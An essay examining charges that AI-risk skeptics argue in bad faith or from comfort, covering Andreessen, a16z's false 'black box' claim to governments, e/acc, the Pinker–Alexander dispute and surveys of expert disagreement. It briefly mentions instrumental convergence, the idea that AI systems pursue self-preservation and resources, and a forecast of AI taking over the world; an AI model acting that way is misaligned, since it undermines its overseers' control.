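Much of Andreessen's essay was about motives. He borrowed an old account of Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers stood to profit from the ban. In his version, some people honestly fear AI, while others want regulation to protect their businesses from competition. The next month he repeated the theory on a podcast his firm sponsored, and Fortune (2023) summarised it as a claim that "bad-faith actors" had co-opted legitimate calls for regulation. LeCun made a similar accusation while at Meta. Futurism quoted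 him as saying the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying".

So the skeptics were explaining away their opponents' views while Mowshowitz was explaining away theirs. A large AI company might well gain from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, and a venture capital firm with stakes in those rivals gains if the rules never pass. Each side can be right about the other's interests without learning anything about how dangerous AI is.

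The Techno-Optimist Manifesto, more a creed than an argument, followed in October 2023. Andreessen wrote that "everything good is downstream of growth" and proposed putting intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and driving both to infinity. He also wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was a form of murder. If he means that, he has a moral reason to fight regulation, and we don't need a hidden strategy to explain his opposition. Mowshowitz later called the manifesto's position "Lawful Stupid", a gamers' term for characters who follow their code even when doing so is plainly disastrous.

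Some evidence suggests that Andreessen treats other subjects the same way. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, from late 2025, describes him dismissing past fears about outsourcing because by 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Outsourcing moves jobs between countries, so a world total hardly bears on the complaint. He also dismissed the fear that AI will concentrate power by noting that some 600 million people use it, but wide use would give power to whoever controls the systems. In both cases he answered an easier question and treated the original one as closed. Nonzero's author doubted that he was "consciously dishonest" and preferred Sinclair's explanation about salaries. Carelessness would explain the examples just as well, and neither explanation requires Andreessen to hold a secret opinion about extinction.

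### The "black box" claim

The case against Andreessen's firm, a16z, is stronger when it concerns a statement that anyone in the field could check. The firm told both the British parliament and President Biden that the "black box" problem had been resolved, and that this ensured the integrity of open source models. The claim supported the firm's position by removing an objection to letting anyone download and modify powerful systems.

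The claim was false. Researchers had taken only some promising first steps toward understanding how models work, and in a later essay Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still called this "a task of overriding importance".

Andreessen, his co-founder Ben Horowitz, LeCun and the programmer John Carmack all signed the letter to Biden. Press Herald also named the heads of the AI startups Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify as signatories. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter and, like Casado, admitted that the claim was false. LeCun's signature makes his candour harder to defend, because he knew the field far too well to believe the claim. He may not have read the letter closely either, in which case he wasn't lying but still lent his authority to a statement he hadn't checked.

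In his links post for February 2024, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*, Scott Alexander wrote that a16z either didn't understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury. He directed readers to Mowshowitz's discussion of the firm's claim. On LessWrong, one person suggested that researchers shared the blame because they had oversold their progress, and that they should write more defensively. Another disagreed, saying the firm was telling "bald faced lies to major governments".

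Alexander omits a third possibility, that whoever drafted the sentence may have read about a promising result, wanted it to settle the matter and never asked an expert. That would still be bad faith, since nobody cared enough to check a paragraph that went to two governments. Casado's pinned post is also evidence of bad faith.

The following year, the firm similarly said that SB 1047 would make developers prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for certain hazardous purposes. As *Lies and deception* pointed out, the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. The article is scathing about a16z but credits two other critics of the bill, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, with arguing in good faith. This contrast helps show that the charge is about particular false statements rather than opposition to regulation.

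Mowshowitz's harshest language therefore fits a16z's lobbying much better than Andreessen's essays, because the lobbying submissions contained a false statement of fact that the firm was fully able to check. Andreessen may well believe the bad arguments in his essays.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement begun in 2022 that favours the fastest possible technological progress, especially in AI. Its founder posted on Twitter as Based Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023 using voice-matching software. In a long post responding to this, Mowshowitz first condemned Forbes for exposing him, then stated his main claim in a heading, that Jezos "Advocates Actions He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone".

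Mowshowitz's charge against Jezos was different from the ones he had made against LeCun and a16z. He didn't think Jezos was hiding anything about the future he wanted. He said that Jezos accepted human extinction, considered it good and would agree with that description. Yudkowsky said that he and Jezos seemed to disagree only about whether the outcome would be good or terrible, not about which actions lead to which outcomes, so it was unclear what they would debate.

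Mowshowitz distinguished the founder of e/acc from his followers. He cited surveys suggesting that perhaps 15 percent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the founder's position. He thought most of the others held one of several more reasonable views and hadn't thought such scenarios through. He urged them to drop the label and say what they believed.

Some readers thought he had got Jezos wrong as well. One quoted the movement's manifesto at length and complained that the post spent more time on what Yudkowsky thought Jezos believed than on what Jezos had written. According to the manifesto, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. It also says not to worry about intelligent machines with no inner experience, because conscious minds will outcompete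 them.

Those passages support part of Mowshowitz's reading, since someone who wrote them would not regard the replacement of biological humans as a catastrophe in itself. But moving consciousness into machines might mean that existing people continue in a new form, and one commenter said he would be happy to live as an upload. Another passed on a friend's argument that e/acc supporters assume AI will turn out well by default. In the friend's view, there would be no market incentive to destroy humanity, and Jezos had said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The friend thought Jezos would welcome AI outliving humanity if an asteroid struck, because that would be better than nothing surviving, but this is very different from wanting the asteroid to strike.

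If that is right, Yudkowsky was mistaken to think the two sides agreed about outcomes. Part of their dispute is factual, about whether very capable machines would be conscious and whether they would care about anyone else. Another commenter quoted a prediction that AIs of almost any design would value other sentient minds, and said it was close to his own view, with caveats. The manifesto's confidence on this point is based on a claim about competition for which it gives little evidence. Other readers had trouble finding a settled position under the jokes and physics jargon, so Mowshowitz seems too certain about what Jezos believed.

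Jezos's position is sincere. Mowshowitz wrote that Jezos "believes in something, and he owns it", and invited him to state his views on the record. Mowshowitz instead questioned accelerationists' sincerity over how they treated their opponents. When Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate Jezos, Jezos refused and accused Patel of wanting to promote worthless cryptocurrencies, and Mowshowitz wondered whether Jezos believed the absurd things he said about people who disagreed with him. Mowshowitz also accused the writer Mike Solana of gaslighting for calling e/acc "just a funny, technologically progressive meme", replying that memes don't write manifestos or demand that people declare which side they are on. The reply was fair, though people who share a joke can start to behave like a faction without anyone having lied about it.

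Mowshowitz expected the label to fade within a year or so. The politics lasted longer, and by late 2025 Nonzero described Washington's AI policy as "in the hands of accelerationists", referring to investors and officials who promise that AI will be good for ordinary people. They don't say they would accept human extinction, so the frank disagreement about values that Mowshowitz found in Jezos can't explain their position.

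## Objections to judging motives, and the evidence about them

The simplest objection to how Mowshowitz writes about skeptics is that a motive can't make a claim false. Even if LeCun's salary at Meta had fully explained his opinion of AI, the opinion could still have been right.

Mowshowitz agrees that people should answer an opponent's arguments rather than speculate about motives. In *The Dial of Progress*, he complained that people who dismiss extinction risk were "resorting to Bulverism and name calling", and he asked everyone to stop. But the essay is also his own clearest case of Bulverism. He wrote it after deleting his rebuttals of Cowen and Andreessen, so it explains why they argued badly and mostly leaves out what was wrong with their arguments.

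Mowshowitz usually answers an argument before he questions the motives behind it. He had already answered Cowen's earlier essay passage by passage, and he criticised Bostrom's assumptions before he commented on what Bostrom wanted to find. The charge of Bulverism applies only to people who question motives without first answering the argument.

Motives also matter when readers have to trust a claim they can't check. Few members of Parliament could check a16z's black box claim, so they had good reason to care that the firm invests in AI. Cowen, by contrast, set out his premises in his essay, so anyone can examine them, and knowing his motives wouldn't help.

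### Money and identity on both sides

People who worry about AI also have salaries, reputations and friendships at stake, and skeptics have diagnosed them just as freely. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that they share a "bad epistemic habit" of stacking one dubious assumption on another. Tyler Cowen quoted the passage that year in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and called it harsh but not far from his own view.

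One reader of Don't Worry About the Vase made a similar diagnosis of Mowshowitz himself, arguing that visions of AI doom and AI utopia both come from dissatisfaction with ordinary life. Mowshowitz replied that the modern world is full of wonders and offered to talk by video. The reader then made a serious argument about stagnation. Someone moved from 1910 to 1960 would find a world transformed by plumbing, electricity, antibiotics and air travel, while someone moved from 1960 to 2010 would mostly find better versions of familiar things. The reader then returned to motives, saying that a certain kind of person "needs to believe that his times are special".

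The stagnation argument was worth having, although AI's progress since then has made it much harder to believe the reader's conclusion that there is nothing special about the present. The diagnosis was worth very little, because a person who needed to live in special times might also happen to live in them.

The fullest argument about financial motives took place under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay attacking the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It bears on charges like Mowshowitz's, though it was not about him. One of the essay's authors had co-founded Mechanize, a startup that works to speed up AI, and a reader suggested that the founders' financial interest had shaped their reasoning.

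Another participant answered that the same logic applies to MIRI, which pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. This participant thought that donations would probably stop if the two men announced that the risk was low, and that both would struggle to find other work, while Mechanize's founders could easily move into safety research.

Several people disputed this. A former MIRI intern had earned nearly as much there as Soares, and said that a researcher preparing for AI disasters at OpenAI starts at $310,000 to $460,000 before equity. Soares had been an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could presumably go back. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, might become billionaires. Yudkowsky said he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice, in 2001, when he decided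 that making AI safe might be a problem, and in the early 2020s, when he concluded that technical work would not solve it in time.

MIRI's critic had a good reply. If Yudkowsky's ability to earn enough elsewhere shows that money hasn't corrupted him, the same is true of Mechanize's founders, who could have kept their old jobs. The critic didn't think money had corrupted either side, and had brought up the salaries to show how easy the accusation is to make.

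The Mechanize founder defended himself by citing hundreds of skeptical comments and posts he had written from 2023 onward, before he had any plan to start an AI company. He thought people overestimate the influence of money and underestimate that of friends and colleagues. Someone replied that his record ruled out plain deception but not motivated reasoning, because people will give up a lot to keep a consistent picture of themselves. The reply is correct and applies equally to Yudkowsky.

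The financial stakes are not equal, since a salary is much smaller than a founder's share of a successful AI company. But selection could fully explain why people's views on AI risk match their financial interests, even if those interests biased no one's reasoning. People who aren't worried about AI are more willing to found AI companies, and people who are very worried go to work at places like MIRI.

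Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than having little to gain. In an essay rebutting theories about worriers' motives, Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo evidently means what he says, but that doesn't make his estimate of about an 80 percent chance of extinction correct. Alexander also remarks in brackets that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried", without spelling out the implication.

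### Whether anything could count against the charge

Someone who calls skepticism cope can explain almost any skeptic with that theory, by treating confidence as denial and careful reasons as a sophisticated way to stay comfortable.

Mowshowitz's readers showed how easily people can see different motives in the same posts when they discussed Cowen. One reader's interpretation was nearly the opposite of Mowshowitz's: Cowen was trying to draw attention to AI risk and push people worried about it to improve their arguments, without being written off as one of them. Mowshowitz thought this too clever to work. He pointed out that Cowen's advice, such as getting car dealers in Republican states to sign a statement about extinction, would not improve anyone's case. Another reader wondered whether Cowen had already confirmed Mowshowitz's theory in private and Mowshowitz couldn't say so, which would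 make even Mowshowitz's silence support the theory.

The best reply is that a charge of bad faith can be tested if it is specific. For example, readers can check whether someone kept repeating a statement after admitting it was false. Mowshowitz also wrote that if he had misunderstood the skeptics, he wanted to know what was really going on, and that he would welcome a similar effort from them to understand his side.

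Mowshowitz also does not treat all disagreement as cope. In November 2026, Scott Alexander argued against a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), in which people quit building dangerous AI without waiting for everyone else, though he still supported advocacy for a global pause. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) called many of Alexander's arguments "quite poor by the standards that Scott Alexander would apply to himself".

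In 2023, Mowshowitz looked for a hidden strategy behind Cowen's and Andreessen's posts because he thought such intelligent men were arguing so badly. Three years later he thought Alexander, whom he also considered intelligent, was arguing badly, but Mowshowitz's title suggested confusion. If confusion can explain Alexander's essay, it can also explain Cowen's post, which is a problem for the 2023 theory.

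Some critics are also very hard to describe as coping. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible AI skepticism, which accepts that AI is improving quickly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, far surpass people at almost everything and transform the world within a few years. Williams thinks his best arguments show at most that these forecasts are wrong about speed and scale. He says none of these arguments is decisive, so governments should take seriously the possibility that he is wrong, a concession that someone looking for comfort would probably not have made.

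Williams isn't quite a skeptic in Mowshowitz's sense, because a slower transformation could still end badly. But Mowshowitz's sharper accusations wouldn't apply to him at all, and he counts Pinker among the responsible skeptics.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the essay on MIRI's book, directs a complaint about testability at the other side of the debate. According to the essay, the chapter on why AI would acquire the wrong goals contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company training an AI named Mink, but practically no research on real systems. This criticism concerns the book's evidence, and adding that Yudkowsky and Soares were frightened or well paid would not strengthen it.

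### What accusations cost

Accusing people of bad motives may also drive away critics who could have changed their minds. The argument over MIRI's pay is a small example. The participant who brought up the salaries admired the essay and regretted that it had drawn a long quarrel about money and only one comment on its substance. People then argued about whether an endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions to an AI company, and one offered to bet $10,000 that Anthropic wouldn't pay $3 billion for it. A moderator eventually asked everyone to focus more on the arguments and rebuked one participant for insulting another. That participant had already decided the forum was mostly no longer worth reading.

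People have also complained about Mowshowitz's tone. In a dispute over the AI 2027 forecast, which describes AI taking over the world within a few years, one person objected that he had made too much of a critic's use of the word "bad". A more sympathetic observer listed him among writers who post constantly, argue with many unreasonable people and end up snapping at some of them.

Harshness may not achieve much either. The technologist Anil Dash, quoted in Willison (2025), agreed with nearly every common criticism of AI but said that competing to phrase it scathingly had done "zero to slow down adoption". Dash was talking about criticism of AI products, though, and adoption is a poor measure of whether insults change a skeptic's mind. His remark is a reason to doubt that harshness works, but it isn't evidence that harshness backfires.

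Staying polite has drawbacks too. If a firm gives a government a false statement and nobody says that it should have known better, it has little reason to check the next one. This is a reason to name a16z and quote what it said, but not to write about "ruthless liars" without naming them, because readers can't tell who is meant and every skeptic can feel accused.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, saying Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward zingers and are a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence, called Alexander's integrity inspiring and denied ever calling him names. He still considered most doom scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

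In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He promised to answer Pinker's arguments before impugning his honour, and did so. Pinker had argued that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument required only that this trend continue until AI passed human ability. He also cited research finding that animals good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and said the same holds across generations of AI.

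Alexander's most damaging point was that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better, and each time it did. That record gives readers a reason to discount Pinker's next forecast whatever his motives are, and calling him dishonourable adds nothing else they can check.

But accusations don't always drive opponents away. The insult provoked Pinker into a longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which takes about 52 minutes to read. Its first heading is "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had said he wanted to ask Pinker on stage after every sentence. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, observed that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation but shouldn't be banned. Alexander's support for a pause makes that agreement weaker than it sounds.

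### What drives the disagreement

If cope or bad faith explained most skepticism, long and careful discussion between honest people should narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), bringing together 22 people, half concerned about AI and half skeptical, to look for the questions that divided them. The concerned participants were specialists, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

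The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much toward the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, and expected the answer to one of the best to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing.

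Twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed, can't represent everyone who holds either view. The study also can't rule out motivated reasoning, since stubborn people on both sides would have produced the same result. But it shows that the disagreement can persist through weeks of good-faith effort, and that much of it may concern timing. One would expect this from many of the questions Mowshowitz collected in *The Crux List*.

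Superforecasters have also underestimated AI, with no obvious motive for doing so. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. An error that large is a reason to trust their AI forecasts less, and it can be explained without assuming that comfort or money biased them.

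Skepticism may also come from unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal will find resources and self-preservation useful. The least concerned experts knew the fewest safety concepts.

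This fits Mowshowitz's complaint that some people never seriously consider the arguments. However, Field measured only a correlation. Learning the concepts may worry people, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence isn't arguing in bad faith by ignoring it, and explaining it briefly would help them more than accusing them.

Alexander also cites a much larger survey of AI researchers. He says most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. This undercuts the marketing story. It also weakens the claim that incentives explain lower risk estimates, because nearly half the researchers put the risk below 10 percent, and most of the sample had no AI company paying them to say so. However, an estimate of 5 percent isn't skepticism in Mowshowitz's sense.

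None of these studies measured comfort. The best evidence that cope exists is Masley's admission in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options from a buffet* (2026) that he is drawn to the view that AI will make the world strange without endangering it, because that is what an upbeat person who likes technology would believe. When he walks past his local bookstore in Washington, AI risk seems shallow and unreal to him. He thinks the same impulse would have led him to play down both world wars before they started, and he suspects that many other people feel it.

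Masley is probably right about the bias, but he found it by examining his own mind, and Mowshowitz can't examine Andreessen's. A different self-image could also bias someone toward believing in doom. Masley had spent time talking students out of an unreasonable belief that climate change would soon destroy society.

### Industry money and the 2026 backlash

Organised funding behind an argument is easier to document than a person's need for comfort. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned about AI's dangers, in posts that drew 173 million views. A fierce campaign against AI safety advocates followed. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the campaign. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack,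 such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", and found that all nine spiked after Coxon resigned.

Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, a16z, the *All-In* podcast and industry-backed political groups. He has a stake too, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. He acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve suspicion as well.

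His evidence supports the claim that industry insiders amplified the backlash. It can't show what share of all skepticism came from insiders, because he went looking for accounts that were already pushing the message. The spike is also weak evidence of coordination, because people who sincerely thought Coxon was wrong would have posted most in the days after 173 million views, just as people who agreed with him did.

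Even a coordinated campaign can employ people who believe what they say. Johnston also found that Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and other commentators with no apparent link to the industry posted a great deal, as did a few people on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype. Sponsorship can't explain what they wrote. For the accounts that do have ties, knowing who paid would help explain why so many people saw a post, but Johnston would need something like Casado's pinned post to show that its author was insincere.
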